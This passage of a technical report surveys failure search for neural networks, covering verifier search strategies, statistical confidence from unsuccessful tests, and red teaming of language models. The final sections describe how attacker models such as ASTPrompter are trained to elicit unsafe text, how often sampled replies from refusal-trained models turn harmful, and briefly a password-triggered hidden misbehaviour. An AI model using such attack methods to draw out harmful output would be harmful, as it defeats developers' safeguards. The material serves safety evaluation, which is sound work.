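A verifier can also use search to decide which case to examine next. Fukuda and colleagues do this with Monte Carlo tree search in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025). Their program splits a problem into cases when the bound is too loose and the resulting candidate counterexample is a false alarm. It gives each new case a reward that estimates how likely the case is to contain a real counterexample, and it spends more time on the branches with the highest rewards.

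A good ordering of cases helps a verifier mainly when the specification is violated. Suppose a proof would need 1,000 cases. If exactly one of them contains a counterexample, a verifier that checks them in random order will reach it after about 500 cases on average, while one that uses a good ordering might reach it after ten. If the specification holds, the verifier has to prove all 1,000 cases regardless of order.

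*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) criticizes the tree search because a misleading estimate can send it into the wrong branches, and proposes a method called Oliva. One version of Oliva adds randomness to the order in which it explores branches, so a second run with a different seed can take another route through the tree. The paper also describes an approach by Guo and colleagues for image classifiers, which treats each possible wrong label as a separate case and starts with the labels most similar to the correct one.

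The verifier ACT draws on several of these ideas and came tenth in 2026. This result is weak evidence about the ideas, because ACT differs from the leading tools in many other ways.

### Proofs that narrow a search

Bounds can also help a falsifier by showing where it need not search. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this to ordinary control programs that run in a loop. One example, a water tank controller, takes one of four paths in each round of the loop, depending on the water level, so ten rounds allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of paths. Running a separate search for each sequence would take far too long.

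RampoNN works in four steps:

1. For each path, a solver computes the range of commands the program can give. For example, when the level is between 5 and 7, the inflow rate can be anything from 0 to 1.
2. A neural network trained on simulations predicts how the water level responds. A second network, built directly from the specification, computes the robustness score.
3. Starting with short sequences, RampoNN computes bounds on the score for every run that begins with a given sequence. If the lowest possible score is positive, all of those runs are safe, and RampoNN skips them. If the bounds include both positive and negative scores, it extends the sequence by one round and repeats the calculation.
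4. A conventional falsifier, S-TaLiRo, searches the full-length sequences that are still uncertain.

Loose bounds would leave almost every sequence uncertain. RampoNN therefore replaces ReLUs with *Bernstein polynomials*, which are easy to bound. For inputs from 0 to 1, a Bernstein polynomial of degree two has the form

c₀(1 − x)² + 2c₁x(1 − x) + c₂x².

For x between 0 and 1, the three weights (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x² are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the polynomial's value lies between the smallest and largest of the three coefficients. With coefficients 1, 0 and 2, the polynomial stays between 0 and 2. Its true minimum is 2/3, so the lower bound is valid but not exact.

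On the water tank, the computed set of outputs for a small Bernstein network was 1.9 times as large as the set found by sampling. For a ReLU network of similar size, it was 4.2 times as large, and for the largest ReLU network about 220 times. Part of this difference may come from training, because the ReLU networks predicted the water level much less accurately. The paper overstates the precision of its largest network for a second example, a car engine. The text gives the computed volume as 19% larger than the sampled volume, but the figures in the paper's table imply that it is about 1,900% larger, or 20 times as large.

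Tsujio and colleagues gave each method three hours. S-TaLiRo searched every sequence separately and ran out of time before finding any failure that needs a long sequence. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks could rule out almost nothing and also timed out. The full version found the most failures and cut the running time by up to 98%.

In the engine example, RampoNN took longer to run as the developer fixed the program. It found a failure in the first version in 40 seconds. The developer added a safety mode, and RampoNN found a failure in the new version in 64 seconds. It ran for 17 minutes on the third version and found no failure. Some of the extra time came from the program growing from one path to four, but a search also can't stop early when it finds no failure.

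The result for the third version is still "unknown", because S-TaLiRo may have missed a failure in the uncertain sequences. Even the sequences that RampoNN ruled out are safe only if the neural network predicts the engine's behaviour within a margin of error that Tsujio and colleagues assume but do not prove.

### A verifier written by an AI

Building a competitive verifier used to take a research group years, but Vibecheck came second in 2026 after two months of development. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines most of the established methods, including bound propagation, zonotopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound program for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new".

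Vibecheck found 1,161 counterexamples and 1,947 proofs, 98% of the winner's total. Its score of 2,279 was well ahead of third-placed PyRAT's 1,814. The same laboratory's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh with 489, though it ran without a graphics processor.

This suggests that writing a strong verifier now takes much less work, at least for people who already know the field. Bak had worked on verifiers for years and helps to organise the competition. The methods were already published, so Claude Code did not have to work out from scratch what a good verifier should do. Many of the problems came from earlier years, so the developers could test each change against them.

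The problems introduced in 2026 better test whether Vibecheck is merely tuned to old ones, although teams could see them before submitting their tools. On a new set about car cruise control, Vibecheck settled 49 of 50 problems and α,β-CROWN settled all 50. On another new set, both tools found all 50 counterexamples, and no other tool scored. On a new set based on the ACAS Xu networks, Vibecheck settled 38 of 50 problems and α,β-CROWN settled all 50.

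## What an unsuccessful search supports

An unsuccessful search always returns "unknown", but some unsuccessful searches are much better evidence of safety than others. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) lists questions that engineers ask about *fuzzing*, the automated testing of programs with generated inputs. They ask what assurance a campaign gives if it finds no bugs, and when they can safely stop it. The answers depend mostly on how the search selected its inputs.

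### Independent random tests

The simplest case is a tester who draws each input independently from the same distribution as real use. Let p be the probability that such an input makes the system fail. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

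Medical researchers call this the *rule of three* and use it when no patient in a trial had a given side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For a sample of 30, the exact limit is 9.5%, close to the rule's 10%.

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the failure probability p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. That would mean about 300 failures in a million uses drawn from the same distribution.

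The 95% means that if p were higher than 3/n, fewer than one tester in 20 would find no failures. This is different from a 95% chance that p is below 3/n. A tester who wants more confidence can replace 0.05 with a smaller number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* suggests for small trials. At 99% the limit is 4.6/n. A single failure among the n tests raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

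The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the checking program catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. A simulator that records only collisions gives no limit on how often a car runs a red light.

### Why guided search could falsify CC4

In the falsification competition, the requirement CC4 concerned the gap between the last two of five cars. Uniform random testing found no violations of it in ten trials of 1,500 runs each. By the rule of three, the failure rate under uniform sampling is therefore below 3/15,000, or 2 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Yet the falsification tools CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten trials.

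Both results are correct because the bound limits only the share of *uniformly drawn* inputs that fail. A guided search does not draw uniformly, so it can reach a region that random testing almost never hits. If 1 in 100,000 inputs fails, for example, 15,000 random tests have an 86% chance of missing every failure.

A region can contain a tiny share of the inputs and still cover most of the range of every input variable. In the competition's fixed format, an input for the five cars consists of 40 numbers. A box that covers 80% of each number's range makes up 0.8⁴⁰ of the input space, or about 1.3 in 10,000. Every input in such a box could fail without contradicting the bound.

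The bound also does not limit how often the system fails in use, because drivers do not choose pedal positions at random. Random testing never violated the speed limit AT1 either, so the same bound applies to it. But holding the throttle fully open for 20 seconds violates AT1 every time, and drivers do that far more often than a uniform random generator does.

### Correcting for a different distribution

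Importance sampling can estimate the failure probability under the disturbance model p(x) even when the tester draws tests from another known distribution, g(x), that produces more dangerous runs. Each failing run gets the weight p(x)/g(x), and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by n, the total number of runs.

For example, suppose x is the strength of a gust, measured in standard deviations, and the system fails whenever x is above 4. The true failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so 10,000 plain simulations would produce 0.3 failures on average. If the tester instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, about half the runs fail. Each failing run has a weight of exp(8 − 4x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5. With 1,000 such runs, the estimate's typical error is about 7% of the true value. Plain simulation would need about 7 million runs to be as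 precise.

The method works only if g reaches every kind of failure. Suppose the system also fails for gusts below −3.9. These failures are more likely than the first kind, and they bring the true total failure probability to 8 × 10⁻⁵. But a distribution centred on 4 practically never produces such a gust, so the estimate stays near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and its small statistical error does not reveal the missing failures. Testers can reduce this risk by drawing some of the runs from p itself. Long runs are also a problem because the weight of a 50-step run is a product of 50 ratios, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

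Importance sampling can also strengthen the conclusion from a search that finds no failures. Suppose the tester simulates encounters with sharp turns 100 times as often as they occur, so each has a weight of 0.01. If 10,000 independent runs from this distribution produce no failures, sharp-turn failures make up at most 3 in 10,000 such runs. Their probability in real use is therefore at most 3 in a million.

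### When the search adapts

Neither the rule of three nor importance sampling applies directly to Bayesian optimization, tree search or the other guided methods. These methods choose each input based on earlier scores, so the runs are not independent. The inputs are also not drawn from the distribution of real use, and usually not from any fixed distribution that could be used to calculate importance weights.

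ForeSee ran 15,000 simulations without falsifying CC2, another requirement for the line of cars. Treating these as independent random tests would put the failure rate below 2 in 10,000. But random testing finds a failure in about 12 runs on average, so the actual rate for uniform inputs is about 8%, or 400 times that bound. Thousands of runs guided by the same misleading score may provide little more information than a few.

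*STADS* (2018) treats the behaviours of a fuzzed program like species in a forest and estimates the probability U that the next test discovers a new one. The usual estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 12 of the paths through a program have each appeared once in 10,000 tests, U is about 0.12%. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, the estimate applies even to a fuzzing campaign that has found no vulnerability, because a first vulnerability would be a new species.

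1 − U is the probability that the next test reveals nothing new. *STADS* describes it as the likelihood that bugs are absent, which is too strong, because a program can have many bugs while each test has only a tiny chance of hitting one. The estimate also doesn't account for bugs on paths the tests have already taken if those bugs appear only for certain values.

Adaptive fuzzers can make the estimated risk too low because they keep inputs that reached new code and test variations of them. A behaviour that is rare under random testing may then appear many times, so it no longer counts as a behaviour seen only once. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work showing that earlier estimates substantially understate the risk for this reason.

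### The probability that a failure remains

Bayes' rule gives another way to interpret an unsuccessful search, and it does not require random inputs. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the system has a failure, and let d be the probability that the search would find one if it existed. A search can come up empty in two ways. Either a failure exists and the search missed it, with probability q(1 − d), or there is no failure, with probability 1 − q. The probability that a failure exists after an unsuccessful search is therefore

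q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

With q = 0.5 and d = 0.9, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. With d = 0.3, it is 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the search:

| Before the search | After, if d = 0.9 | After, if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 7% |
| 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 90% | 47% | 86% |

The number of simulations does not appear in the formula, so it matters only if more simulations raise d. If the signal format excludes every failing input, d is zero and the probability stays at q no matter how long the search runs. This may be the case for the steam condenser in the fixed format.

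Repeating a search also helps less than it seems to. Suppose half of all possible failures are easy to find, with d = 0.9, and half are hard, with d = 0.1. The average is 0.5, so one unsuccessful search lowers the probability of a failure from 50% to 33%. Any failure the first search missed is probably a hard one, so the average d for a second search is 0.18. A second unsuccessful search therefore lowers the probability only to 29%, rather than the 20% it would reach if the average d were still 0.5. A different kind of search may do better if it finds failures that are hard for the first to find.

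### Estimating d with planted faults

The formula is only as accurate as its value for d. Engineers can estimate d by planting faults in copies of the system and counting how many the search finds. In ordinary software, they make one small change to each copy, such as replacing "<" with "≤", and call the altered copy a *mutant*. For a learned system, they might alter some weights or retrain the network on a few wrongly labelled examples.

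If the search finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the estimate is d = 0.9, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. With q = 0.5, the probability that a failure remains could then range from about 1% to 24%.

A planted fault also tests the program that checks the runs. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that fuzzers usually detect only crashes, so they miss wrong results that don't crash the program. If a search triggers 90% of faults but the checker detects only half of those, d is 0.45 rather than 0.9.

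The larger uncertainty is whether planted faults resemble real ones. *Mutation Analysis* assumes that tests that catch small, simple faults also catch most complicated ones, which is called the *coupling effect hypothesis*. Even with this assumption, it describes the number of undetected mutants as an *ordinal* measure of the remaining defects, which can rank two sets of tests but can't provide the probability that the formula above needs.

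The hypothesis is also harder to apply to learned systems. A programmer's mistake is often a small change to correct code, while a network may fail because its training data contained no snow. Randomly altering weights may cause failures throughout the input space, which almost any search would find, making the estimate of d too high. Using SoundnessBench's counterexamples would make the estimate too low, because its designers trained the networks so that attacks would miss these counterexamples. Real failures that engineers found and fixed in earlier versions are often a better sample, but they tend to be the kind that the engineers' existing methods can find.

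### Part-X and the share of failing inputs

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, tried to build an answer into the search itself. Their program Part-X estimates the *falsification volume*, which is the share of the input space that leads to failure. It works as follows:

1. Part-X divides the input space into boxes and runs simulations in each. Some are spread over the box, and Bayesian optimization chooses the others.
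2. It fits a separate Gaussian process to each box. If the score jumps somewhere, the jump then distorts only the predictions nearby.
3. It labels a box "satisfying" if even a pessimistic prediction of the lowest score there is positive. It labels a box "violating" if even an optimistic prediction of the highest score is negative.
4. It splits the remaining boxes and repeats the process until they are too small or the budget runs out. It also keeps testing the labelled boxes, and withdraws a label if new results contradict it.

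The estimated volume is the share of the input space where the Gaussian processes predict a negative score. Pedrielli and colleagues then repeat the whole search many times and compute a 95% interval from the results.

They tried this on the F-16 model, which must avoid hitting the ground for 15 seconds. They varied the starting altitude and, for each one, ran Part-X 50 times with 5,000 simulations each. They compared this with 250,000 uniform random simulations:

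| Starting altitude (feet) | Random testing found a failure | Part-X runs that found one | Estimated share of failing inputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | yes | 50 of 50 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 to 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2,338.4 | no | 4 of 50 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 to 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,338.5 | no | 0 of 50 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2,350 | no | 0 of 50 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 to 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

At 2,300 feet, the estimate agrees with random testing, which gave 6.8 × 10⁻⁴. At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found failures that 250,000 random tests had missed. The two results are consistent because, by the rule of three, the failure rate could be as high as 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ after 250,000 tests without a failure. At 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a failure, but in the closest run the jet cleared the ground by less than an inch. The estimate there reflects the Gaussian processes' uncertainty about scores so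 close to zero.

The F-16 problem has only three inputs and a fairly smooth score. Part-X's intervals in the 2026 competition tables, which date from Khandait's 2022 thesis, are much less reliable. Khandait and colleagues report an interval of exactly zero to zero for several requirements that can fail:

| Requirement | Part-X trials that found a violation | Result from another method |
|---|---|---|
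| AT52 (stay in second gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it), fixed format | 10 of 10 | random testing: 10 of 10 |
| CCx (keep all four gaps between the cars above 7.5), fixed format | 10 of 10 | ForeSee: 10 of 10 |
| AT51 (the same rule for first gear), free format | 0 of 10 | ForeSee: 10 of 10 |
| CC4, fixed format | 0 of 10 | ForeSee: 8 of 10 |
| AFC33 (limit the air-fuel error at high throttle), fixed format | 0 of 10 | ForeSee: 10 of 10 |

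For CC4, the true share of failing inputs may be so small that an estimate of zero is nearly right. That doesn't explain the zero estimate for AT52. Random testing needed 74 runs on average to violate AT52, so more than 1% of inputs fail. Part-X found violations in every trial and still estimated the share at zero.

This can happen because the interval measures how much the estimate varies between repeated searches. In the F-16 results, its upper end is about two standard deviations above the average estimate. If every search produces the same wrong estimate, the interval shrinks to a point. An upper end of zero therefore suggests that all the searches estimated zero, which may only mean that all their Gaussian processes were wrong in the same way. Such errors are likely for a gear rule because its score can jump. Khandait adds that for AFC33 a positive estimate appears at a higher confidence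 level.

Pedrielli and colleagues also prove bounds on how much of the space Part-X mislabels. The proofs assume that the score is smooth within each region, that the right settings for the Gaussian processes are known and that the first samples give a good fit. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee can be very weak, because the guaranteed probability is a product with one factor per box. At a 5% significance level, a box with 40 samples contributes a factor of at most 0.72. With 20 such boxes, the guaranteed probability is at most about 0.1%. The formula comes from learning theory for independent samples, but Part-X chooses some of its samples adaptively.

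The falsification volume differs from the probability that a failing input exists, although the paper's conclusion describes it as that probability. In the F-16 model at 2,300 feet, the volume is below 0.1%, but a failing input certainly exists. Part-X is more useful for showing where to test next, a use Pedrielli and colleagues also recommend.

### Grids that amount to a proof

Another way to judge an unsuccessful search is by how thoroughly its tests covered the input space. Some systems have a known *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. For these systems, a test whose output is a margin m away from a violation rules out violations at every input within a distance of m/L. If the regions ruled out in this way cover the whole input space, the tests prove that no violation exists.

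In the two-neuron network from earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the limit on y is 2.5. If neither x₁ nor x₂ changes by more than δ, each ReLU's input changes by at most 2δ, so y changes by at most 4δ. This gives L = 4, with distance measured as the larger of the changes in x₁ and x₂.

Testing the 16 points where each input is −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75 is enough to prove the specification. Every point in the square lies within 0.25 of a tested point, and the highest output in these tests is 1.5. The output anywhere in the square is therefore at most 1.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.5. Proving a limit of 2.01 the same way would take a 200 by 200 grid, or 40,000 tests, because the margin is much smaller.

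The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points for two inputs and 10¹⁰ for five, the number of inputs to an ACAS Xu network. A computer that evaluates a million points per second would finish the five-input grid in under three hours. With ten inputs, the grid has 10²⁰ points, and the same computer would need about 3 million years. Using a finer grid only where the margin is small saves many tests. A verifier that splits the input space does much the same, but with better bounds for each piece.

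The Lipschitz constant L must come from a proof, because measuring the changes between neighbouring tests would miss a narrow spike between them. The method also fails if a gear shift makes the score jump. No finite L then holds for inputs on opposite sides of the jump, so even a fine grid of tests can't rule out failures between the tested points.

### Neuron coverage

A grid is infeasible for high-dimensional inputs such as images, so some researchers measure coverage inside the network instead. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above a chosen threshold. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers check which lines of code their tests have executed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on neuron coverage and related measures. Some of the reviewed methods alter existing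 inputs to raise coverage, while others use coverage to choose which inputs to label by hand.

All of this assumes that tests with higher coverage are more likely to reveal errors. The assumption has some basis, because if no test has activated a neuron, the tests have not exercised whatever it contributes, which might be the network's response to a rare road sign. DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage in 2017, found thousands of errors in image classifiers, driving networks and malware detectors. But it also searched for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, so we can't tell from its results how much coverage helped.

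Full coverage, though, can be very easy to reach. In the two-neuron network, the single test (0.5, 0) activates both neurons and so gives 100% coverage, but if the limit on y were 1.9, the network would still fail along the whole right edge of the square. Neuron coverage also would not expose the narrow spike from the start of the report, because any test to the right of the spike activates all three of its ReLUs.

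The experimental evidence is also mixed. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure by adding a term to existing attacks that pushed them towards higher coverage. The resulting tests revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and were skewed towards certain classes. Guo and colleagues still list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. Engineers can therefore use coverage to find what they have not tested, but high coverage is weak evidence that no failures remain.

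### When a conclusion expires

A conclusion from an unsuccessful search applies to one system, one specification and, if it is statistical, one distribution of inputs. A change to any of them can invalidate the conclusion.

Suppose 1% of a car's trips are in snow, so about 100 of 10,000 failure-free tests were in snow. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for groups of patients, and it puts the failure rate in snow below 3%. If the company then sells the same car in a colder country, where 10% of trips are in snow, failures in snow alone could reach 3,000 per million trips. The original limit for all trips was 300 per million.

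Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, including those the old version handled correctly. Rerunning the old tests can catch new errors, but if developers used those tests to fix the system, re-establishing the 3/n bound requires new random tests. A network that failed five of 10,000 tests and then learned the right answers to those five can pass all 10,000 and still fail on similar inputs outside the test set.

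If an engineer changes the specification by lowering a speed limit from 120 to 115, recorded random tests remain useful because a program can check them against the new limit. Recorded runs from a guided search are less useful because the search was directed at violating the old limit. If the engineer instead widens the set of allowed inputs, the old runs provide no evidence about the added inputs.

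## Searching for failures in language models

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It writes a reply by drawing one token after another. Testers can search it for failures with the same loop they use for a car: choose an input, run the system, score the result and use the scores to choose the next input. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

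| Part of the search | Car or aircraft | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | controller and vehicle | model, with its instructions, tools and filters |
| Disturbances | pedal positions, gusts, other pilots | user messages, documents, results from tools |
| One run | a simulated drive or flight | a conversation |
| Specification | speed stays below 120 | for example, no detailed help with chemical weapons |
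| Score | distance from the limit | a rating from a second model, the *judge* |

People often call this kind of search *red teaming*. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

### What gets lost

Throttle positions vary continuously, so a slight change to a promising input will usually give a similar score, but text is discrete. The small models in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 5 × 10⁹³ prompts of 20 tokens. Prompts with the same meaning can also have very different effects. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had a model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways that were not designed as attacks. For one question, the worst rewording raised the estimated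 probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. A surrogate model based on the assumption that similar inputs have similar scores is therefore unreliable for language models.

The same prompt can also pass once and fail the next time, because the model draws its tokens at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. Each model answered every question once by always picking the likeliest token, and then 10,000 times with random draws:

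| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A specification for a language model therefore has to state how often a failure may occur, as well as which inputs it covers.

The figures in the last column depend on the judge, because the more than 15 million answers are too many for people to read. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers to the same question, so some of the questions in that column may have had no harmful answer. A car's robustness score doesn't have this kind of error, because a program computes it directly from the recorded speed.

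The specification is the hardest part to replace. Nobody has defined precisely which texts are harmful, and tests may rest on whatever their author thought reasonable. In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined tests that an earlier tool, AgentEval, generated for customer-service programs. Between 22% and 36% of these tests required behaviour that the program's instructions, tools and knowledge base did not define. A program that fails such a test may not have broken any rule.

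### Likely prompts that lead to unsafe text

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models. An attacker model acts as the environment, and the model under test is called the "defender". Each run starts from a harmless Reddit conversation, to which the attacker adds text and the defender continues it, for three turns. As with aircraft, the aim is to find failures that are likely to occur, rather than failures that require a strange string of symbols, which ordinary users will hardly ever type.

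The reward for each turn is

α u(s′) + ζ u(a, s′) + γ log p(a | s) / |a|.

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the attacker's text, |a| is its length in tokens, and s′ is the defender's continuation. The function u is the probability that a text is unsafe according to Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta. The first term rates the continuation alone, and the second rates it together with the attacker's text, because two harmless texts can be harmful in combination. The third is the average log-likelihood of the attacker's tokens under the defender model. The constants α, ζ and γ weight the terms.

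To train the attacker, the program samples two attacks at each turn, runs the defender on both and ranks them by reward. A training method called identity preference optimization then makes the attacker more likely to produce the higher-ranked attack, and the updated attacker produces the next round of attacks.

The main defender was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which can continue text but has no training in following instructions or refusing requests. Hardy and colleagues compared their attacker with four other sources of attacks:

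| Source of the attacks | Unsafe continuations | Mean log perplexity of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Llama trained on prompts known to elicit toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier attack tool | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Prompts written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Llama without further training | 2.6% | 3.07 |

*Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so a lower value means the attack's text is more likely. The paper's abstract reports a success rate 5.1 times as high with inputs 2.1 times as likely, but the two factors appear to come from different comparisons. ASTPrompter's success rate was about five times that of the Llama model trained on toxic prompts, but that model's attacks were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter.

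ASTPrompter divides a prompt's log-likelihood by its length, so the result describes an average token rather than the whole prompt. An average token in its attacks has about 55% of the probability of one from the untrained Llama, which makes a 20-token attack about 160,000 times less likely than a Llama text of the same length. The original form of adaptive stress testing would count this difference in full because it adds up the log-likelihoods of all steps. ASTPrompter's likelihoods also measure what the defender would write, which may differ from what people would type.

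In another experiment, Hardy and colleagues trained attackers from four models and tested each one against all four models as defenders. The choice of attacker mattered far more than the choice of defender. Continuations had an average unsafety score of 66% to 76% when the attacker was Mistral 7B, but only 6% to 7% when it was TinyLlama. A tester who used only the TinyLlama attacker would have judged the same defenders to be much safer.

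Llama Guard provided both the reward and the final measurement, so the attackers may have partly learned to exploit its mistakes. Hardy and colleagues left instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, for future work.

### Testing applications and agents

Companies often need to test an application built on a language model rather than the model alone. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) studied the order in which to run existing tests when each one is expensive. At each step, their method picks the input that differs most from those that have already passed. They tried it on 46 tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They scored how early the failures appeared on a scale from 0 to 100, where a random order scores about 50. With the best measure of difference between texts, the method scored about 7 points higher than random order on average, but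 results varied by task, with a gain of 34 points on one and a loss of 14 on another. The method needs a known correct answer for every test, which exists for arithmetic but not for most open-ended requests.

Single prompts can miss failures that develop over a conversation. In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) start with an everyday dilemma and have a second model add pressure in each round, such as urgency or a conflict of interest. They rate every reply on several scales, including toxicity and failure to refuse, and calculate how far the ratings move between rounds. This distance doesn't show whether the replies got better or worse, so testers also have to look at the ratings themselves.

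An *agent* is a language model that can act through tools, for example by cancelling a booking. AdaT², published in October 2026, tests customer-service agents using only their messages. It holds exploratory conversations with the agent and extracts rules from the replies, such as a rule that all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class. A language model then writes tests for each rule and varies them using a list of 91 instructions, such as "omit one required input". In one experiment, 126 rules gave 11,466 combinations of rule and instruction, of which a single run could try 400.

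AdaT² chooses the variations with a *bandit algorithm*, which, like Monte Carlo tree search, favours options that have worked well so far. Lin and colleagues give no reward for a test that the agent fails, because a failed verdict can also come from a badly written test or a mistake by the judge. The algorithm therefore favours usable tests, whereas a falsifier for a car searches for failures.

Adaptive selection required fewer attempts than random selection but did not expose more faults. On the airline agent, AdaT² needed about 52 attempts to produce a set of tests, compared with about 75 for random selection. With either method, an average of only 0.3 valid tests per run failed. Bayesian optimization needed about as few attempts as the bandit algorithm, but it used the same variation in 95% of them.

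### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A pre-release test may contain a thousand prompts, while a popular model receives billions every day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate what will happen at the larger scale. They start from the *elicitation probability* p(x), the probability that prompt x leads to the unwanted behaviour in a single reply. It is more informative than a pass, since prompts with probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹ will both pass almost every time.

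They convert each probability into a score,

ψ(x) = −log(−log p(x)),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall along a straight line for high scores. Let a be the slope of this line and b its intercept. At the score that one prompt in n exceeds, log(1/n) = aψ + b. Solving for ψ and converting back gives the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds:

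Q(n) = exp(−exp((log n + b) / a)).

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which does not follow from its previous line.) Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, so −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top prompt in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast shrinks it by a third again at every further step:

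| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes only a single pass through the network.

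The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

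In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, partly because 100 replies are too few to measure probabilities much below 1%, which leaves less room for large errors. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about when the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

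Small risks also add up across prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 10⁻⁵ probability of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. The forecasts would probably also miss a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password, because the password would not affect the ten highest scores in the test.

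### Sampling failures or extrapolating to them

If a failure occurs once in a billion runs, even measuring its probability is difficult. Wu and Hilton compared two approaches to estimating such probabilities on small language models with one, two and four layers. Each approach had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular target token first as the next token when given a random prompt. The true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton knew from 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of prompt, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost never have produced a target token.

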